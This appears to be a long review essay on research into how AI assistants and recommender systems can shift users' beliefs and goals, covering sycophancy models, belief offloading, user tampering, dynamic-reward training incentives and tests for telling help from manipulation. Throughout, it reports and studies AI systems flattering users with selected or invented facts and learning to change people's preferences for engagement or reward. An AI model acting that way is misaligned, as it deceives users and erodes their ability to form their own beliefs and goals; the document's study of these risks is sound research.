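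The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other. Let λ1 be the weight that the assistant gives to people's stated certainty and λ2 the weight that people give to the assistant's, where 1 means as much weight as they give their own. With n people, each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled certainty by n × λ1 × λ2. When this product is below 1, the recycled certainty shrinks with each trip, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. When it is above 1, recycled certainty grows exponentially while the evidence from measurements grows only linearly, so the group never corrects the errors of the early rounds. In simulations, the group converged on the true value when the product was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

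With 100 users, weights of 0.1 on both sides are enough to reach the lock-in threshold. With one operator and her own assistant, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, which requires at least one of them to give the other more weight than itself. The lock-in result therefore applies mainly to populations that share an assistant, and to a single working relationship only when one side is very deferential.

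Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each held an opinion on a contested topic from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model, which had formed its own view by reading theirs. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and ended up clustered near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had told the agents how far to trust the authority, and the agents received no new facts about the topic. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work through language, but it is weak evidence about how people would behave.

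The researchers looked for evidence on people in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models through a free website. They measured how varied the concepts in users' own messages were. If the loop operates, variety should fall over time and fall faster each time a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. Among concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5. All three version changes they could test coincided with a downward turn in their main measure. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two results were statistically significant.

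Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics could also mean people had learned which requests a model handles well. Even if the drops are real, they concern what users write about, and an officer can ask about fewer things without wanting anything different.

The second model, from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), needs only one user. She starts at even odds on whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which favours the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the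 opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that every reply is impartial.

Each supporting fact multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, so she passes 99 per cent certainty once one side has twelve more facts than the other. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99 per cent certain of the false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, half did. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

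The chatbot in this model favors neither view and agrees with whichever one the user voices. That kind of adaptation protected the operator in the small model, but here it harms the user. She is uncertain, so the view she voices in any one round is only a sample from her beliefs, and the chatbot's reply confirms it. If she happens to voice the false view in the first few rounds, that support leads her to voice it more often.

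Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helps, though less than one might expect. When the user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot gives her a supporting fact 40 per cent of the time, while one that may choose the more agreeable of two true facts can do so 64 per cent of the time. A user who has been warned that the chatbot may be sycophantic, and who estimates how often from its replies, goes wrong much less often. She still goes wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of the replies are sycophantic. At higher levels the flattery becomes obvious and she stops believing it. With a warned user, the sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts did more damage than the one that could invent them, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

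This result concerns factual beliefs rather than goals, but a change in belief can change a goal. The officer presumably wants to recommend expansion only if the scheme works. If twenty agreeable replies persuade her that it does, her goal changes for what she would consider a good reason. The model does not cover questions of pure value, such as how much a trainee's confidence should matter relative to her wages, because there are no facts for a chatbot to select.

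Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, treats the result of Chandra and colleagues as a lower limit on drift, because real users bring emotion, vague aims and a long shared history. Yao illustrates this with an invented scene in which an exhausted employee tells her assistant that she doesn't want to write a report that night. The assistant has learned how much the job matters to her and takes each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish, and eventually she gives in. The scene is plausible, but it doesn't follow that real users would drift at least as much as the simulated one. The simulated user is an ideal reasoner, but it gets information only from the chatbot and believes everything the chatbot reports unless warned. Real people talk to colleagues, ignore much of what they read and cling to old opinions, and any of these could make them drift less.

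### Belief offloading

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) examine how an accepted suggestion might become part of someone's outlook. They define belief offloading by three conditions: the person adopts a belief because of how the system framed, combined or recommended it; she reasons from it or acts on it; and it continues to guide her later in other settings. For the officer, this would mean adopting the assistant's idea that a good scheme is a growing scheme, drafting next year's budget accordingly, and judging a different programme in the spring by whether it grew.

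Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person has a system do research but makes the decision. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. He shops there for months and comes to see himself as the kind of person who does, although by his own values he would have chosen ALDI, a cheaper chain. If he had asked for a comparison of prices and quality and then picked ALDI, he would have delegated only the search.

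The account adds a route that the other mechanisms leave out. Once someone has adopted one central belief, others can follow from it without further suggestion. The officer's goal could therefore change even if no proposal mentioned it, or if she corrected every proposal that did.

The paper is a conceptual analysis without data, and its conditions are very broad. A student who learns from a good teacher to distrust averages, applies the lesson, and keeps applying it for years goes through much the same three stages. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a chatbot generates a belief the user would not have produced independently, instead of passing on one that somebody holds. But good teaching often leads students to beliefs they would not have produced independently, too. Guingrich and colleagues also leave open whether people can offload moral commitments or beliefs that define who they are,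 the cases that matter most for the claim that proposals set goals.

### Whether a goal resists better than an estimate

The best experiments supporting this view involve small matters. Participants guessed at figures they had no reason to know, or put a price on a keyboard or half a minute of noise. None of them were working in their own field on something they would be held accountable for. Experiments with AI writing tools are closer to an operator's situation than experiments with a wheel of fortune.

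The evidence on stakes is mixed. Anchoring persisted when people were paid for accuracy and when the business students' prices could lead to real purchases, but the sums were modest. The model by Castro and colleagues gives a clearer prediction. If the match between text and ideal matters four times as much to everyone in the worked example, while effort matters as much as before, the share who accept the default untouched falls from 61 to 38 per cent. The other 62 per cent do the work themselves, so high stakes protect most people in the model by leading them to put the assistant aside. High stakes do little for those whose ideal was already close to the default.

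Expertise should help where experts find out about their mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman describe experienced flight instructors who had concluded that praise made trainees worse and harsh criticism made them better. An unusually good or bad landing tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the instructor says, so years of practice had reinforced the error. The instructors' mistake was different from anchoring, but an operator has a similar problem with feedback. Her board can tell her that a figure was wrong, but she can't see the report she would have written without the assistant.

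The students who priced the keyboard also produced a more encouraging result. Although their social security numbers more than tripled the amount they offered, the vast majority still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They could rank the items without knowing how much they wanted each one. If goals resemble these rankings, they should be hard for proposals to change. The officer will probably still prefer an accurate report to an inaccurate one, however many drafts she reads.

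That stability may be limited to easy comparisons. In the averages Ariely and colleagues report, four of the five groups valued the rare wine above a design book, but the group with the lowest numbers valued the book more. With about eleven students in each group, this could be chance. But we would also expect it if people compare two wines directly and have to guess what a wine is worth compared with a book.

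Much of what an operator wants also concerns how much of each thing to include. An assessment and a pitch can contain the same sections and the same true figures but give different amounts of room to growth and cost. The officer could keep all her original rankings and still end up with the pitch if the drafts had shifted her sense of how much coverage of growth was enough. The account of Ariely and colleagues implies some limit to this, because an arbitrary first value influences a person only within the range she already finds acceptable. A contract or a clear request from the board narrows that range. The claim that proposals can take an operator far from her original goal depends on whether the range itself moves after many small acceptances, which their experiments don't settle.

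## The case that training can reward changing the user

An operator's goal can shift as they accept many small choices from the assistant, even if the assistant's default lean is an accident of its training data. Some researchers worry that training can also reward a system for changing its users. Suppose a developer rewards a system whenever people react well to its output, and adds up the rewards over many rounds. The system can get more reward by serving people better as they are, but also by making them easier to satisfy.

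Training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before high rewards. If changing people leads to high rewards, and the training method can detect that connection, training will strengthen the behaviour that changes them, even if the system doesn't understand what it is doing.

### Recommenders that change their audience

The argument arose with recommender systems, which choose the articles, videos or products each user sees. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave the problem a general name, auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a program's incoming data caused by the program's own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its readers, but also by making their interests more predictable or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.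 Such shifts are sometimes welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether a program can learn from it. An incentive stays hidden if the training method never connects the behaviour with its reward. For instance, a recommender that learns only from the current click isn't rewarded for making next month's clicks easier to predict.

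They built small tests to find out when incentives stay hidden. In one, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers trained the program on the current reward alone, so it should have learned to defect, and with a simple training method it almost always did. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that tended to cooperate were more likely to be receiving the higher reward from earlier cooperation when they were compared. Even without an outer loop, programs trained with a common method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five.

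The researchers also simulated a news service in which seeing an article always raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back less often if the top article didn't interest them. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so researchers testing a weak system could have missed it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift in interests into the simulation. The result is therefore weak evidence about real readers, but it does show that developers can bring out a hidden incentive by changing how they select models, without changing the reward.

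Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders whose designers reward them for long-run engagement. They call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later. To decide whether a recommender has learned to do this, they compare its strategy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change preferences.

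Their simulated recommender offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for the others. Articles from the opposing side raised partisan users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75 per cent. The recommender spent about the first quarter of the session learning what the user liked. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist user, on whom opposing articles had no such effect.

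A simple rule, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to the source with the most clicks per article, earned about as much reward. The recommender therefore gained little by tampering, yet it learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it. Evidently even a small incentive can matter, at least for an efficient learner. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a method that provably approaches the best strategy, but the methods large companies use have no such guarantee.

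In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how such a strategy could harm simulated users. These users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting them toward those tastes. A far-sighted recommender produced 7.49 units of engagement per user, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original tastes, the far-sighted recommender's score fell to −0.08 and the short-sighted one's to 1.99. On average, users of the far-sighted recommender were therefore choosing items they would originally have considered worthless. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would gain by changing preferences, which may not be true in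 real settings.

### When the person who scores the work can change

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues extends the argument to any system that learns from a person's judgments. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of repeated decisions. This has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The dynamic-reward version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how she judges an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. (The letter s below stands for a state of the world, not for the rate at which goals move in the small model.) A round then works as follows:

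- The world is in state s, the person is in cognitive state θ, and the system takes an action a.
- The world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).
- The reward for the step is R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ determines how the person rates it.

For the charity's evaluation officer, s is the current draft, a is the assistant's next proposal, and θ includes her goal for the report. The formula for θ′ includes a, so the assistant's proposals can change the standard she uses to rate later ones.

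R_θ can also score steps that the person took in a different cognitive state. While the officer wants a plain assessment, she can rate the pitch she might welcome next month, and if she comes to want the pitch, she can rate her old draft. If every version of her would prefer the same course of action, the designer can choose it. Otherwise the designer needs an objective, a rule that turns the whole course of events into one number, and must decide which version's ratings count.

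In an invented example with three rounds, the assistant can serve the officer's present goal by writing a plain assessment each time. She rates each draft 5, for a total of 15. The assistant can instead shape her goal by opening with a case for expansion. She rates that draft only 2, but it changes what she wants, and she rates the next two pitches 8 each, for a total of 18. Judged by her original goal, those two pitches are worth 1 each, which would bring the total to only 4.

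A far-sighted assistant that adds up her ratings as she gives them chooses to shape her, because shaping earns a total of 18 and serving her present goal earns 15. A short-sighted assistant considers only the first round, where shaping earns 2 and serving earns 5, so it serves her present goal. An assistant that scores every round by her original goal also serves that goal, because serving then totals 15 and shaping totals 4.

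Over two rounds, serving and shaping would both have earned 10. Each further round of pitches adds 3 to shaping's advantage. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for a person who can change once and can't change back. If her average rating after the change can be higher than any average she would have given without it, a system that adds up her current ratings and looks far enough ahead will have an incentive to change her.

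### Eight objectives

The same paper compares eight objectives. The table applies them to the officer, on the assumption that her goal would have stayed the same without the assistant.

| Objective | Preferences that score each round | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that moment | Shape | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Shape, in nearly every case | Ignores all earlier objections |
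| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Serve | Can hold people to goals they have outgrown |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, ignoring later rounds | Serve | Misses delayed harms and benefits |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Serve | Gives no credit for improving on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that moment, which must develop as they would have without the system | Serve | Often permits only doing nothing |
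| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of her | Depends on what she would do alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Final reward can favor shaping because it scores every round by what the user wants at the end. The method sounds reasonable, since people often judge a piece of work best once it is finished. But an officer who now wants the pitch gives the last two rounds a total of 16, so shaping wins unless she rates the first draft below −1 in hindsight.

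Initial reward ignores any later change in the user's preferences, so whether it protects users depends on the preferences they start with. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 before the change and 100 after it, so under real-time reward the system gets more reward by converting him if there are at least three rounds. Under initial reward, the system would leave Bob a sceptic if he started as one, but if he started as a believer, it would keep him one and try to convert him again if he ever lost his belief.

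Initial reward doesn't always keep people as they were, either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. According to his original preferences, the assistant should urge him into poetry. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life, but the objective gives no weight to his new opinion.

A myopic system, which optimizes only for immediate reward, can't plan to change someone for a later reward, but it can still influence people in ways that are rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust later, so only a recommender that optimizes for longer-term results is discouraged from showing it. YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to reduce clickbait. Optimizing over a shorter period therefore removes some kinds of harmful influence and encourages others.

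Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, a rule that accepts a course of action only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as not having the system. Among the courses that pass, it rules out any that could be improved for one version without making another worse off. In the officer's case, the result depends on what she would have had without the assistant. If she would have had no report at all, worth 0, both versions of her prefer the pitch to nothing, and the rule permits shaping. If she would have written a plain report worth 4 a round by her original goal, having no assistant scores 12 by that goal and the shaped course scores 4, so the rule forbids shaping.

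Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula can settle all such cases. They describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her into exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, so a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two alike, even though many people would call Diana's trainer helpful and Bob's recommender manipulative.

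### Remedies that need to know the path not taken

One remedy is to reduce a system's reward when it changes people. In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on the sum of three scores for each item, which measured how engaging it was by the user's current tastes, by her original tastes, and by the tastes she would have developed anyway. The score by original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement by current tastes fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, below even the short-sighted recommender's 5.71. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement would probably disagree.

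The researchers estimated the tastes that users would have developed anyway by simulating users who saw random selections of items. Random selection at least removes any strategy from the recommendations. The method would work less well for an assistant, because offering the officer random paragraphs would reveal little about what she would have wanted if she had written the report alone.

Mistakes in this estimate can make the penalty meant to prevent shaping favour it instead. If her goal would have stayed the same, scoring the three-round example in the same way gives 45 points for serving and 26 for shaping. But suppose the designer wrongly predicts that she would have come to want the pitch after round one anyway, and would then have rated a plain assessment at 1. Serving then scores 15 + 15 + 7 = 37, and shaping scores 18 + 4 + 18 = 40.

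In practice, a designer would have to use records of what users saw and chose to learn how their preferences change. The researchers trained a model on such records and used it to train and judge recommenders. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the unpenalised far-sighted one. It gave that system a score of 2.05, judged by the tastes users would have developed anyway, when the true score was −1.09. The model also needed the correct general rule for how tastes lead to choices, though moderate errors in that rule did little harm to its predictions.

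Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove the incentive without rewarding the system for keeping people the same. They call a part of the world delicate, a person's preferences being a typical case, if designers can't easily say what it should be like and deliberate action could easily harm it. Under their proposal, the reward counts only the effects of the system's actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

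To calculate this, the designer picks a default action and predicts how the person's preferences would develop after it. Every other action then gets the reward it would earn if her preferences developed that way. If the default is to write the plain assessment, the officer's goal stays the same, so the shaped course scores 4 and the assistant gains nothing from changing that goal. Krueger and colleagues also favour removing the incentive to change preferences over rewarding a system for preserving them, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence.

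The calculation needs a prediction that experiments can't supply, except for effects one step ahead. A researcher can give one officer the pitch and another the plain draft, but no one can observe an officer who has received the pitch and whose goal develops as if she hadn't. The designer has to predict that case from a causal model of how drafts affect goals, and errors in that model carry over into the reward.

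Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method also does not prevent side effects. An assistant with nothing to gain from changing the officer's goal may still change it. Their approach is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to influence it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but anchoring and small acceptances give reason to think that an operator's goals may not be.

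### What would have to be true of assistants

Developers mostly don't train assistants the way these simulations assume. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, raters compare replies, and a preference model learns to predict which they will prefer. The assistant then trains on the preference model's scores, often one reply at a time. Training on single replies would compare the 2 with the 5 in the officer's first round without counting the later 8s. The preference model normally stays fixed while the assistant trains on it, so no reply can make it score later replies more generously. The raters are also usually not the operators whose goals might drift.

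This argument is strong against the fear that ordinary training rewards an assistant for slowly working to change someone's aims, but weaker against the fear of influence within a single reply. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so flattery, a confident tone or the omission of awkward facts can raise the score at once. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues therefore likens this kind of training to final reward as well as to myopic reward. Even the short-sighted assistant would choose the opening case for expansion if the officer found it so persuasive that she rated it at 6 straight away.

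The longer-term incentive can arise only if the reward comes from people whose goals the assistant has had a chance to change. Ratings at the end of long conversations would meet this condition, and so would regular retraining on users' reactions, which Cursor already does with its autocomplete. Training with simulated users meets it only if their goals can change. In DiscoverLLM they couldn't, because the simulated users' lists of requirements were fixed.

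People also have to become easier to please, and nothing guarantees that. An officer who has learned to care about growth may demand better evidence for it. If she rated the later pitches at 6 instead of 8, the shaped course would earn 14, less than the 15 from serving her. The influence also has to work often enough. If the opening pitch fails to change her goal and the assistant goes back to plain assessments, the total is 12. Shaping therefore beats serving on average only if the pitch changes her goal more than half the time.

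Even when training rewards changing the user, a system may never learn to do it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists possible reasons, including too little data, too little training and a learning process that settles on an adequate strategy instead of the best one. Experiments that train language models on user feedback can test whether the models learn to change users.

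Finally, training has to connect later ratings with earlier proposals. The most direct way is to reward whole conversations. Developers who do this often give later rewards less weight. In the officer's case, serving the user earns more total reward than changing the user if each round has less than about 62 per cent of the weight of the one before.

Training can also reward changing the user in a less obvious way, through an outer loop like the one in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A company could train each version of an assistant only on single replies, then give several versions to different groups of users for a month and keep the one with the most satisfied group. A version that happened to make its users easier to please would have an advantage, even though training never rewarded any single reply for that effect.

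Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with context swapping, which regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment so that another learner benefits from any change it has made. A company could do the equivalent by repeatedly reassigning users to different versions during the trial. The technique worked well in the small tests but not in the simulated news service.

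## The case that forming goals together is part of good help

Context swapping, like the earlier penalties and causal models, treats a system's influence on people's wishes as something to remove. People who see shared goal-setting as part of good help object that an operator often has no finished goal to protect. She works one out by looking at options, trying some of them and hearing objections, and an assistant that drafts and suggests can't avoid taking part. An assistant that left her wishes unchanged would be like an editor who corrects only the spelling of a muddled book. On this view, influence is not wrong in itself, so critics have to say which kinds are wrong and why.

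### Goals that take shape in the work

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, so two fair ways of asking should produce the same ranking. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes two decades of research in which the rankings often differed. For example, many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but ask for more money to give up their chance at the large one. On Slovic's account, people often construct a preference while answering, so it is unclear in what sense they had it before.

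If the charity's evaluation officer has no view on charts until she sees one, showing her a chart doesn't override her wishes. The less settled a preference is, the less there is to violate. But the same research also supports the other side, because less settled preferences are easier to shape. *The Construction of Preference*, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes people building preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. The students whose social security numbers affected their offers for a keyboard were relying on a misleading cue.

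Some preferences are more settled than others. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort them into passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They cite research in which people kept their goals while switching between ways of reaching them. In other studies, choosing an option changed how much people liked it mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The claim that nothing is settled yet therefore has good support when applied to preferences about charts and chapter headings, but less when applied to the officer's belief that the trainees come first.

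People also revise their aims when they work alone. Hayes and Flower (1980), in *Writing as Problem Solving*, studied writers through protocol analysis, in which people typically think aloud as they work, and observed that writing can change the writer's goals. Their model of the process included four other features of writing but not this one. Their better-known theory of 1981, as *the process of writing* (2026) summarises it, holds that planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing can each take place inside the others at any moment. A goal that changes between round one and round twenty therefore doesn't prove interference. The comparison is limited, though, because the officer, unlike a writer working alone, reacts to sentences that reflect an assistant's lean.

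More direct evidence comes from people who judge a model's output for a living. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria for judging outputs, writes automatic checks for each one, and asks the user to grade sample outputs as good or bad. It then keeps the checks that agree best with the grades. Nine people who had built products with language models used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They judged how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had followed instructions to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, describe each name in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

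Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of failure they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs if most of the items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People discover through grading the criteria they need in order to grade. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this very useful, but grading first didn't stop revisions.

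The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the matter, because participants were fitting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, as teachers revise a marking scheme after reading students' essays. A study of nine people in single short sessions can't establish that, or show whether the new rule on proper nouns was better. The two participants may have realised that their first rule was needlessly strict, or lowered their standard to what the model could manage. One of them also admitted failing outputs only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which looks like the effect Ariely and colleagues found, where earlier prices served as precedents for later ones.

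If standards form during the work, developers can at least help people form them carefully. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a system that proposes borderline cases, asks the user to explain why an answer is wrong, and keeps every judged case as a test for later versions of the instructions. In a controlled study with 16 people, those who used it wrote more detailed instructions and were more satisfied than those who used a simpler tool. The stored cases also let users compare a new standard with their old judgments. EvalGen allowed a similar comparison, and several participants changed their earlier grades.

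### What a good assistant would do

A longer example shows what this view requires in practice. In January, a founder wants to open one bakery that employs people from his street, and he discusses his plans with an assistant twice a week. By September, after about 70 conversations, he is looking for investors in a chain of twelve shops and says he is glad he thought bigger. During those conversations, the assistant correctly worked out that a single shop would pay him less than his present job, which he hadn't known. It also answered most of his questions about money by suggesting more shops, and rarely mentioned higher prices or a business partner.

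Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences like the founder's form in three stages. He first evaluates each plan separately under each of his values, such as local jobs, income and independence. He then weighs those verdicts against one another as far as he can, and finally decides. An assistant that learns only his final ranking doesn't know his reasons, so it will be bad at predicting how he would judge a plan he hasn't considered.

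Sometimes a person can't rank two options even after weighing them. Someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one to the other nor find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. It may be the strongest support for the whole view, because it extends the argument from charts to the largest decisions in a person's life. Advice that tips such a choice doesn't override a preference, because the person has no preference between the options. The founder may face such a gap between a few jobs on his own street and many jobs elsewhere.

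One proposal is that an assistant should serve the preferences the founder would have if he knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It deals well with the calculation of his income, which told him something about a goal he already had, but badly with a change in his values, because it assumes he had a true set of preferences from the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have assistants meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by everyone with a stake in them. This leaves much to settle, because a cautious accountant and an ambitious business mentor both fill recognised roles but would probably give the founder opposite advice about twelve shops.

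Kanwal and Tran are more specific about the limits. They build on the dynamic-reward model by adding the person's beliefs, and by separating the assistant's advice from the way designers present it. The assistant should improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not create lasting conflict between his wants, goals, commitments and values.
- He should approve of the course of events when he looks back at the end.
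- His preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been in some comparison case.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind his preferences should not grow.
- When his goals are uncertain, he should keep his options open, and the assistant should help him do so.

The fourth constraint applies to what the founder ends up believing, so an assistant would break it by describing only the chains that succeeded, even if every description were true. The first constraint is easier to satisfy in a bad way. If the founder's wish for local jobs conflicts with his plans to expand, an assistant could end the conflict by talking him out of the local jobs.

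Kanwal and Tran write the third constraint as a formula. For each conversation, it takes the distance between the founder's expected preferences with the assistant and his expected preferences in the comparison case, then adds up these distances over time. Suppose that, on a scale where one bakery is 0 and the chain is 1, the founder reaches 0.9 with the assistant but would have reached 0.2 without any advice and 0.6 with a human mentor. The assistant's influence at the end is then 0.7 compared with no advice, or 0.3 compared with the mentor. Kanwal and Tran say that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that a tutor may be a fairer one than no help at all.

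The sum also gives odd results. A gap of 0.1 that opens in the first of 70 conversations and stays open adds up to 7, while a gap of 0.5 that opens in the last one adds only 0.5. A second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap at any moment, so his preferences could still jump to the cap in one conversation. And because the formula compares averages, it would show no influence from an assistant equally likely to push him the same distance in either direction. Kanwal and Tran offer their formulas as a sketch, and a designer could fix these faults. Choosing the comparison case is harder because it requires deciding how much influence is normal.

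A third proposal relies less on the assistant's judgment and more on record-keeping. Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft want people and AI systems to share a lasting record of goals. Each entry would describe an outcome, who is responsible for it, when it is due, which broader goal it serves and which steps lead to it. The record would also track changes and distinguish what the person proposed from what the system proposed. A goal the system inferred would stay provisional until the person endorsed it. The founder could then see that the chain entered his plans in March as the assistant's suggestion, and that he had attached it to "earn a decent living" but never to "employ my neighbours".

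Molinaro and colleagues cite a practical reason for involving people in this way. In one study, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by an AI system, even though the system's goals were equally relevant and better worded. The researchers who ran it attribute the difference to a sense of ownership. A designer who wanted people to follow a suggestion could exploit this by leading them to restate it in their own words, and a record of authorship would then credit the suggestion to them. Molinaro and colleagues worry more that employers could use such records to monitor staff, and that approving every update would be a burden.

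### Telling help from manipulation

People who defend shared goal-setting still need grounds to object when an assistant goes too far. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible preference changes from manipulation. Writers on the subject have proposed several tests for telling the two apart.

The most familiar safeguard is to ask the user first. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) suggests that a recommender could tell a user how an item would change her preferences and ask whether she minds, as film ratings warn viewers. Suppose the assistant had told the founder in January that its advice might lead him to want a chain. He might well have refused the advice, and he would then have missed the calculation of his income too.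 He could not judge whether the result should change his plans until he knew it. To warn him, the assistant would also have had to predict the effect of 70 conversations, none of which had much effect by itself.

Consent works better if it follows the film ratings more closely, since these describe what a film contains without predicting how it will affect the viewer. The founder could agree in January to hear about costs and risks, but decline unrequested ideas about the size of the business. He would then be consenting to kinds of influence without having to foresee their results.

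Kanwal and Tran include approval afterwards because it leaves room for learning. They measure a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events by the preferences he has at the end. The founder's case passes easily because he is glad about the chain. But if the assistant had talked him out of every ambition, he might now be equally glad of a quiet life with one shop. Both outcomes could pass the test, so it can't show which of them was help. Final reward has the same weakness because it scores every round by what the person wants at the end.

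The problem is older than AI. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to explain adaptive preferences, wishes people have trimmed to fit what they can get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum with a similar point. If every bank had refused the founder a loan, he might have come to approve of staying small without any advice. The two participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns may have adapted to a model's limits in the same way.

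Later approval is still some evidence, because people sometimes withhold it, and users in recorded conversations have expressed regret about acting on an assistant's advice. Regret is strong evidence against an influence. Gladness is weak evidence for one, but the founder's would count for more if he had spent a few weeks away from the assistant, reread his January plan and found out how each change came about. Many theories of people's true interests require similar conditions, such as full information and time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves preferences about how to choose, and that some people feel most like themselves when emotional and under pressure.

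Another test is whether the person knows about the influence. Some philosophers hold that manipulation must be hidden, but Ashton and Franklin agree with those who think people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence. The founder may know that the assistant favours growth and follow it anyway. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warning users about sycophancy reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Good influence can also go unnoticed, as when an apprentice baker picks up her teacher's idea of a proper crust. Awareness matters mainly because people can't object to an influence they don't know about.

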